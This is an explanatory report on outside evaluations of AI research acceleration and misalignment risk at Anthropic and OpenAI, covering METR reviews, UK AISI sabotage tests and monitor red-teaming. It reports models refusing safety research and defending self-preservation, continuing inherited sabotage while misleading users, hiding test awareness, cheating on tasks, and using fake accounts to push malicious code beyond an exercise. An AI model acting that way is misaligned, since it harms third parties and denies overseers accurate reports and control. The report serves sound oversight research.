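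METR asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed, because the two can differ widely. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the researcher appears to work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But the website may add little to the research, and the researcher probably wouldn't have built it without AI.

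| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Increase in speed, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Increase in value, around March 2026, by three different questions | 1.4x to 2x |
| Increase in value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3x |
| Increase in value expected by March 2027 | 2.5x |

The last two rows use the same wording as the question that produced the 2x estimate for March 2026.

These figures may be too high. In METR's earlier trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR's own employees, who were likely to know this, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

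Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with unusual experience with AI or unusually strong views about it. METR removed ten respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers, leaving the 349, but this would not have caught answers that were consistent and wrong.

Experiments that might check such estimates are becoming harder to run. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit of AI too small, and METR (2026) judged the results unreliable.

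The survey therefore cannot establish how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic or OpenAI. It is mainly useful for showing that the wording of a question can change the answer from 1.4x to 3x, which matters when a developer's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR recommended that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge staff output more accurately.

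### What a comparison adds, and what the companies withheld

A review of one company cannot show whether a problem comes from that company's methods or is common across the industry. METR found agents cheating and exceeding their instructions at several developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as one company's training mistake. It also found that every participant's best model still needed written reasoning for long chains of thought. A regulator considering a rule to preserve this dependence would need to know that it holds across companies, which Anthropic's risk reports alone could not establish.

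Comparing four developers at once meant examining each in somewhat less depth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR later spent about 11 weeks analysing data from Anthropic alone.

The Frontier Risk Report describes monitoring as varying in quality but does not rank the four companies. METR let companies redact or anonymise their non-public information and noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

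METR stood by its conclusions and stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to them. The omissions may therefore have done little to hinder readers' understanding of the overall level of risk. They did more to weaken accountability, because a company with poor monitoring faces less public pressure to improve if outsiders cannot identify it. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

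The option to leave silently could also have affected which companies appear in the report, because a company could read METR's private assessment of it and withdraw before approving any disclosures. All four named participants stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company started the process and left.

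## Government institutes and the claim that models will not sabotage AI research

METR gave little weight to staged tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to make such tests more realistic. It gives models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, then checks whether they sabotage safety research.

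### A simulated job at an AI company

The institute shared its first results in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model simulates another's workplace, writing the users' messages and inventing the output of every tool. Sonnet 4.5 was the simulating model in every test, including the tests of Sonnet 4.5 itself.

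When the simulating model improvised, it sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The institute therefore built a copy of Claude Code as Anthropic might use it internally. It worked out the details by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic.

Each scenario combines a research goal with a way of pursuing it. Some goals are ordinary, such as making a model better at mathematics, while others are meant to provoke resistance, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The institute also varied whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user. In one combination, a model might have to write training data that would make it less inclined to preserve itself, and could sabotage the task by writing poor examples.

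Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a small share of conversations, but human reviewers found only false alarms in the sample they checked. The institute found the grader hard to tune without real examples of sabotage to calibrate it against. The paper reports rates but not the total number of runs.

A larger round followed in April 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios in which the model worked without human help. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Again, none sabotaged the research unprompted.

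### Refusals, and what Anthropic changed

The early tests did, however, find that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They objected to taking part in their own training and to some research aims, arguing, for example, that a model's self-preservation could be valid. Refusals depended most on the research goal. Whether the work would change the model itself made no difference to the overall refusal rate.

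A refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because staff can see it. But a model that helps with ordinary research and refuses safety research could still slow safety work relative to other research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when the institute's own staff asked it to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios. Its stated reason was that the research involved deception.

Anthropic had heard no similar complaints from its employees, except that they occasionally had to reword a prompt. It still reproduced the refusals and tried to reduce them in Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's set of reasonable safety research requests, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14%. The institute measured a drop from about 60% to 26%. By April, it found almost no refusals from Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview.

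This is the clearest change that followed from the institute's research tests, though the models may not have stopped objecting. The institute noticed that Opus 4.6 often completed a task while stating its disapproval of the research. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during one refusal and concluded that the model had mistaken a legitimate request for a harmful one. It found no sign in that activity that the stated reason hid a different one.

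### Continuing someone else's sabotage

The April round added a test in which sabotage was already under way. The institute used a separate model to generate a record of an agent reasoning about sabotage and starting to carry it out. The institute then cut the record off partway and presented it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. The tested model could either report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

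Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's private reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know what caused the difference.

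The situation is artificial, but at a company that uses many agents, one could inherit another's unfinished work. The result also complicates Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date. Mythos Preview could be less likely than earlier models to start misbehaving and still be more likely to continue misbehaviour that it finds in its own history. The institute does not know how closely the two tendencies are related.

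### Fewer mentions, better recognition

Souly and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The simulated workplace may look fake, or the task may look like something only a tester would set. To measure the first, they ran real tasks from their colleagues' use of Claude Code through the simulation. When shown a real conversation and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

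The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests, often because they involved unusually sensitive work. Souly and colleagues thought this might be partly unavoidable. They argued that if a company does assign such tasks, a model would be just as suspicious of the real ones, so the test would still represent its behaviour. This argument holds only if the test tasks match the company's real ones, and the institute's comparison data came from its own offices, not from an AI developer.

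Anthropic published the institute's results for Opus 4.6 alongside its figures for two older models:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a possible test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

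Opus 4.6 was the least likely to mention that it might be in a test but the best at identifying tests. A developer that counted only the mentions would conclude that the problem of test awareness was shrinking. Anthropic's internal analysis agreed with the institute's, and the company conceded that Opus 4.6 was "not consistently forthright about this awareness". The mention rates also depend on the test. In the earlier case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it.

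Apollo Research declined to give a verdict because of the same difficulty. In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment but saw the model frequently mention that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### The premise these tests support

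Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied on the premise that the model had no coherent, dangerous goals. The institute's tests support this indirectly. If the model had such a goal, it would probably have sabotaged at least some research that threatened the goal, and the graders or reviewers would probably have noticed. They found no sabotage, so such a goal is less likely.

Either of these "probably" judgments could be wrong. A model might hold back until it was confident of escaping detection, or act only in response to a trigger that the tests did not contain. The recognition results make the first possibility harder to dismiss. They also count against another of Anthropic's premises, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR had already rated that premise "uncertain".

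A test of this size could also miss rare sabotage. Suppose the institute had run each of the 297 scenarios once. A model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would have about a 74% chance of passing them all (0.999²⁹⁷). If a company gave that model 10,000 research tasks a day, the model would sabotage about ten of them.

Finally, the tests cover only sabotage of safety research, which accounts for two of the nine risk pathways in Anthropic's pilot report. Souly and colleagues did not test whether models would plant faults in code, poison training data or distort a company's decisions.

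The institute also did not measure whether a model could sabotage research successfully if it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches tests of that ability. In one, a model writes either an accurate or a rigged summary of a research paper, and a person has five minutes with the original to decide which it is. In another, the model tries to change the results of testing software without a trusted model reliably detecting the sabotage. Poor scores on such tests would support a claim that the model is unable to sabotage research, while the institute's results support a claim that it is not inclined to. A developer could use both claims, since a model that does not attempt sabotage in tests is more reassuring if it would also be bad at it.

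### Misconduct in a different kind of test

UK AISI has caught a Claude model acting outside a simulation, though not while doing AI research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

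In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

These actions differ from sabotaging research to protect a hidden goal, and the test removed safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The actions still show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the task. A model with no recorded sabotage in simulated research might still break rules when it has a difficult target and can reach real systems.

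Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but the company and the institute disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

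### How the institute assesses monitoring

UK AISI also works on claims about safeguards. In July 2026, it published early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that AI companies use internally. In November, it warned that the choice of simulated attacker could make tests of monitors misleading and undermine claims that the monitors are reliable.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude attacks and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the attacks in a test are crude, the developer will report that the monitor catches about 90% of them. A capable model that used only subtle attacks would evade the monitor 60% of the time. Anyone assessing a safety case therefore needs to know both how the testers chose the attacks and how many the monitor caught.

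### The US centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It later replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name, after an executive order directed agencies to use that term. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release and for research on AI capabilities and security. The agreements, signed on May 5, 2026, also allow testing after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*).

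The centre does not appear to have published a test of whether models would sabotage AI research. It has evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it worked with the company Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes.

Its closest work on loss of control is guidance it published with two security agencies on October 16, 2026. The guidance covers incidents in which AI agents breach their operator's controls by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in those controls often, and should watch for agents copying model weights or running models unmonitored (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). METR's rogue deployments would fit this description.

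The guidance also recommends that independent auditors assess a developer's controls and monitoring, and that developers report incidents to the government, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. A reviewer could use these practices as a checklist for a safeguards claim, but they are voluntary and include no judgement of any company.

The centre's future publications are uncertain. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the aggregator Head Topics, says that the centre stopped releasing its regular safety assessments, lacks a permanent director and has begun reporting informally to the White House. The October guidance shows that it has not stopped publishing altogether.

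### Access, publication and legal standing

UK AISI had good access to Anthropic's models in some respects. It received versions before release and could read the Claude models' full written reasoning, which it could not do for GPT-5. Anthropic also let it choose what to test. But the tests of Opus 4.6 took only three working days and used an early version of the model. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

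The institute wrote the summary that Anthropic printed in its system card for Opus 4.6. It also publishes its own papers and posts, but those on research sabotage do not state whether Anthropic could edit or block them. In October 2026, the institute and Anthropic published separate reports on the Mythos 5 incident, so readers could see where their interpretations differed.

Access depends on the developer's cooperation. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The Next Web, which relayed the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, has not verified it. Comparable US organisations reportedly did get access, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. If the report is correct, the institute that had exposed the previous model's misconduct could not check before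 release whether Anthropic had fixed it.

US testing is voluntary too. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). By September, it had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether the framework covered anything relevant to AI research.

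No government review of a whole self-improvement safety case appears to be public. UK AISI has tested one premise of Anthropic's cases and examined companies' monitors, but it has not published a judgement on whether the full evidence justifies a "low" or "very low" rating. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview gives tampering with safety research as an example of the harm it assesses, and Anthropic promised some external reviewers the report's redacted passages. A government institute with that access could compare its own test results with the weight Anthropic gives them in its argument.

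## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 covered the models the company had on July 15. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That figure matters because a model can cross Anthropic's AI research threshold through "dramatic acceleration", which means roughly two years of progress in one. By the time that happens, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that goes on in its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

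From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and on November 5 it published two documents. One reviews the August report's section on automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October and how much of that speed came from AI.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that the company had started this work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the assessment is separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator programme.

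### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report, which it showed to METR, than in the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. Privately, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought that describing this as roughly two would have informed readers better.

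METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The public sentence's "not yet" matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close that estimate was to two, or how uncertain the company was about it. If Anthropic's uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would have been a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance.

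METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. This time it also questioned Anthropic's claim to be below the threshold.

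### What METR could see

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was likely to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data it supplied, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary. It includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, model answers and the amounts that AI agents spent on those tasks;
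- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the strength of its models, both in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of data, and in reinforcement learning;
- the computing power used for training in many areas;
- staff numbers, and records linking progress to particular employees;
- the amount of code staff produced, and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal surveys on how much AI helped each team;
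- documents about research contributions that AI had made autonomously;
- Anthropic's own analyses of acceleration, and its forecasts for a future model.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics agreed with Anthropic but excluding particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met the evaluators often, collected data for them, ran analyses and commented on their work. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring AI research acceleration. Their help probably let METR understand the data much faster, but it also meant that METR relied on employees of the company it was assessing. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa.

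Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases because it considered the material too sensitive, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had been able to run its own tests on developers' internal models. In this review, it could look for inconsistencies in the records but could not rerun tests to check for mistakes by Anthropic.

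### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. An index can cover a longer period by including harder tests that still distinguish the best models.

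To measure the pace, METR compared how fast models' scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On these benchmarks, Anthropic had made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The dates used for the models affect this calculation. Brinsa writes that one of the most useful dates is the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Staff may use a model in their research well before its public launch, and a model that Anthropic never sells has no launch date.

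METR's data included three recent unreleased models, which Anthropic identified to METR only as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Rodriguez says that all three were better than any model the public had seen.

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher estimate to its use of data from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

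The unreleased models also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index has been rising by 5 points every six months, and then one new model gains 15. If later models gain 5 points each, the company has made one leap and returned to its old pace, but if they gain 10 each, the pace has doubled. Anyone whose data ends at the 15-point gain cannot tell which has happened.

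thezvi argues that the public models could support a story of one step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this story out. METR's position, as Brinsa describes it, was more cautious: the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

### How uncertain is the 1.9x figure?

The confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions needed to turn benchmark results into a scale.

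One of those assumptions is about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Ability has no natural unit, so the index has to define how much progress one point represents. If a benchmark contains many tasks of almost the same difficulty, a slightly better model may pass most of them and appear to have improved a lot. Comparing slopes requires a point to represent the same amount of progress for strong and weak models.

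When METR varied this assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1x, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9x. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence other than the index, including material that Anthropic would not let it publish. Most of the team thought that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure close to 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team.

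| METR's range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5x to 2.8x | Uncertainty in the models' scores, in the main analysis of the index |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks |
| 1.3x to 3x | The team's judgement after considering all the evidence it saw |

METR had further doubts about what the index measures. Its tasks are "well specified", meaning that a computer program or a language model can grade the answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was concerned acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Much of a researcher's work is messy, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and a model may not get much better at this even if it gets much better at running them.

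The comparison period could also exaggerate the change. Infobae reports that METR warned Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the earlier example, the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19. If a more normal pace for the earlier period were 12 points a year, the recent pace would be only about 1.6 times normal. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further.

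METR does not appear to have been hoping to confirm this result. thezvi writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year. Evaluators who change their minds after seeing internal data deserve some extra credence, though the data itself could still be faulty.

### Computing power, hiring and AI

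Models have traditionally improved as developers used more computing power to train them, so faster growth in training compute would be an obvious explanation for faster progress. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and confidently ruled this explanation out.

Anthropic was still adding computing power, but it had been increasing its training compute before October 2025 too, and that growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Compute could explain a much steeper line only if it had started growing faster than before.

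METR found it harder to separate AI's contribution from the remaining possible causes. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. A large new source of training data or a research breakthrough might also have started it. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. But Rodriguez said those causes could not explain why the faster pace had lasted so long.

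METR believed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that its share had been growing, but called the figure subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. There is also no comparison company with the same people and computers but no AI assistance.

The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. According to one researcher, staff had often left experiments undone because implementing a single idea could take a day or two, but with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. This probably speeds up research, but it is hard to predict how much, because many of the extra experiments may be useless and some still have to wait for a training run.

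Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. They also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, and METR saw signs that such work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The 80% estimate is much harder for outsiders to assess than the 1.9x figure. METR could publish its analysis of the index, including the alternative assumptions that produce different results. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the attribution to AI, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing.

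### Staff who felt twelve times as productive

Employees gave far higher figures when describing their own work. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji reactions on how much AI helped them. In October, those using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5, the figure was half that, according to The Indian Express.

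METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because their individual productivity is not the same as how fast the company improves its models. METR had already found serious faults in Anthropic's more formal staff survey about Opus 4.6.

Even if the 12x figure is accurate, the company as a whole could be progressing only about twice as fast. Suppose that the tasks AI makes 12 times faster used to take 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and that the other 45% is training runs and other work that AI does not speed up. The new total would be 45% plus one twelfth of 55%, or just under 50% of the original time.

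The real share of work that AI speeds up may be quite different, and people may have exaggerated their own gains. METR concluded only that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they would also be consistent with many other figures.

### Has Anthropic crossed a 2x threshold?

The following illustrative calculation, which is not from METR, shows how people who accept the same data can disagree about a threshold of two.

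If the earlier pace is 1x, the recent pace is 1.9x, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72x. Other causes added 0.18, so without AI the pace would have been 1.18x. AI research acceleration in the usual sense is therefore 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.61x.

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's wider range.

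| Overall pace | With AI's share of the increase only | Without AI's share | Pace with AI ÷ pace without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.06x | 1.23x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.18x | 1.61x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 1.40x | 2.14x |

Every measure of acceleration is below two if the true overall pace is 1.3x or 1.9x, and above two if it is 3x. METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3x or 3x, so it cannot tell from its data whether acceleration is above or below two.

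The choice of measure matters most when the pace is only slightly above 2x. Suppose the overall pace is 2.2x and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The overall pace has more than doubled, but AI alone would have raised it to only 1.96x, and the pace with AI is only 1.77 times the pace without it. With the same 80% share, the overall pace must reach 2.25x for AI alone to account for a doubling, and about 2.67x for the pace with AI to be double the pace without it.

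The calculation simplifies METR's findings. The 1.9x figure covers the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% applies to October 2026, when AI's share was larger than at the start. The calculation also assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at its old pace. If it would have slowed, AI has contributed more than the table suggests.

Anthropic's policy threshold requires the overall pace to double, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. An overall pace of 2x with 80% of the increase due to AI could therefore be enough, even though AI alone would account for only 1.8x. But Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up its research, which is closer to AI's own contribution. A reader could therefore accept METR's October figures and believe both that "not yet by a factor of 2" was still accurate in this sense and that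 Anthropic was at its threshold.

thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". This was her own interpretation. METR had said in its August review only that it was plausible the July models had crossed the threshold.

Another question under the policy is whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR looked for bottlenecks that might prevent this. For example, AI might generate ideas faster than the company's computers could test them, or models might run short of useful training data. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster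 acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in this assessment and warned that it might be missing something important. Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

Some commentators went further. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. These dates assume that a recent trend will continue through the hardest parts of research, where METR's evidence is weakest. One year of faster progress on well-specified tasks is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is weak evidence of when full automation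 might happen.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

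Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

These redactions matter far more than those in the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which had little influence on METR's conclusions. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who did not see this evidence, might have combined it differently. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

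McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still assessing the arguments on both sides.

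His argument is plausible for information about methods. If Anthropic has found an effective way to use AI in reinforcement learning, for example, a competitor could copy it from a detailed enough report. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the decision to redact.

The "roadmap" argument is weaker for information about pace. Boston 25 News reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Competitors could learn something about a company's position from an estimate of how fast it is progressing, but much less about how to catch up. The argument also doesn't explain the difference between the two versions of the August report. The private admission that Anthropic might plausibly exceed a factor of two contains no technique that a competitor could use, and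 it became public in November anyway.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them as the price of the investigation. He supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and said that lawmakers should want to see the full report. If they could read it in confidence, someone other than METR and Anthropic could check the reasoning without publishing a guide for competitors. They would need technical advisers to do this well, given that METR's own specialists disagreed about the evidence.

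### Anthropic's next steps

METR published its findings while Anthropic was preparing to go public later in November. The company had already filed its prospectus with the US securities regulator, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's results suggest that the time between model generations may be shrinking, which gives investors a reason to take seriously Anthropic's warning that its model development might outpace its safety work.

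METR's published findings could not have prompted Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, because he made it on September 12, in the middle of METR's assessment and almost eight weeks before METR published. His November proposal for legislation included embedded evaluators, but Anthropic had already committed to those before METR's reports came out.

In his November 5 post, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also promised new steps to strengthen safety and security, which he linked to AI's continuing rapid improvement and not specifically to METR's findings.

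Anthropic's policy can make an outside review mandatory only after the company itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold. METR could form its own view of the August claim because Anthropic chose to show it the private report and the data.

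## OpenAI's safety cases and its outside assessors

Before 2026, METR's regular work with OpenAI was to assess single models briefly around their release. METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025 and thought it unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through self-improvement. When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had far less internal evidence than it later had at Anthropic.

METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It did not say whether Sol met the lower High level. Its conclusion therefore leaves open how far Sol might speed up research without fully automating it. METR had criticised the same gap in Anthropic's argument in May.

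METR could not base this conclusion on its main measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours.

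METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also had to trust OpenAI's account of much of what happened inside the company, including its reports of misbehaviour and its updated answers to the questionnaire from METR's assessment of four developers. However, METR could read Sol's raw written reasoning itself.

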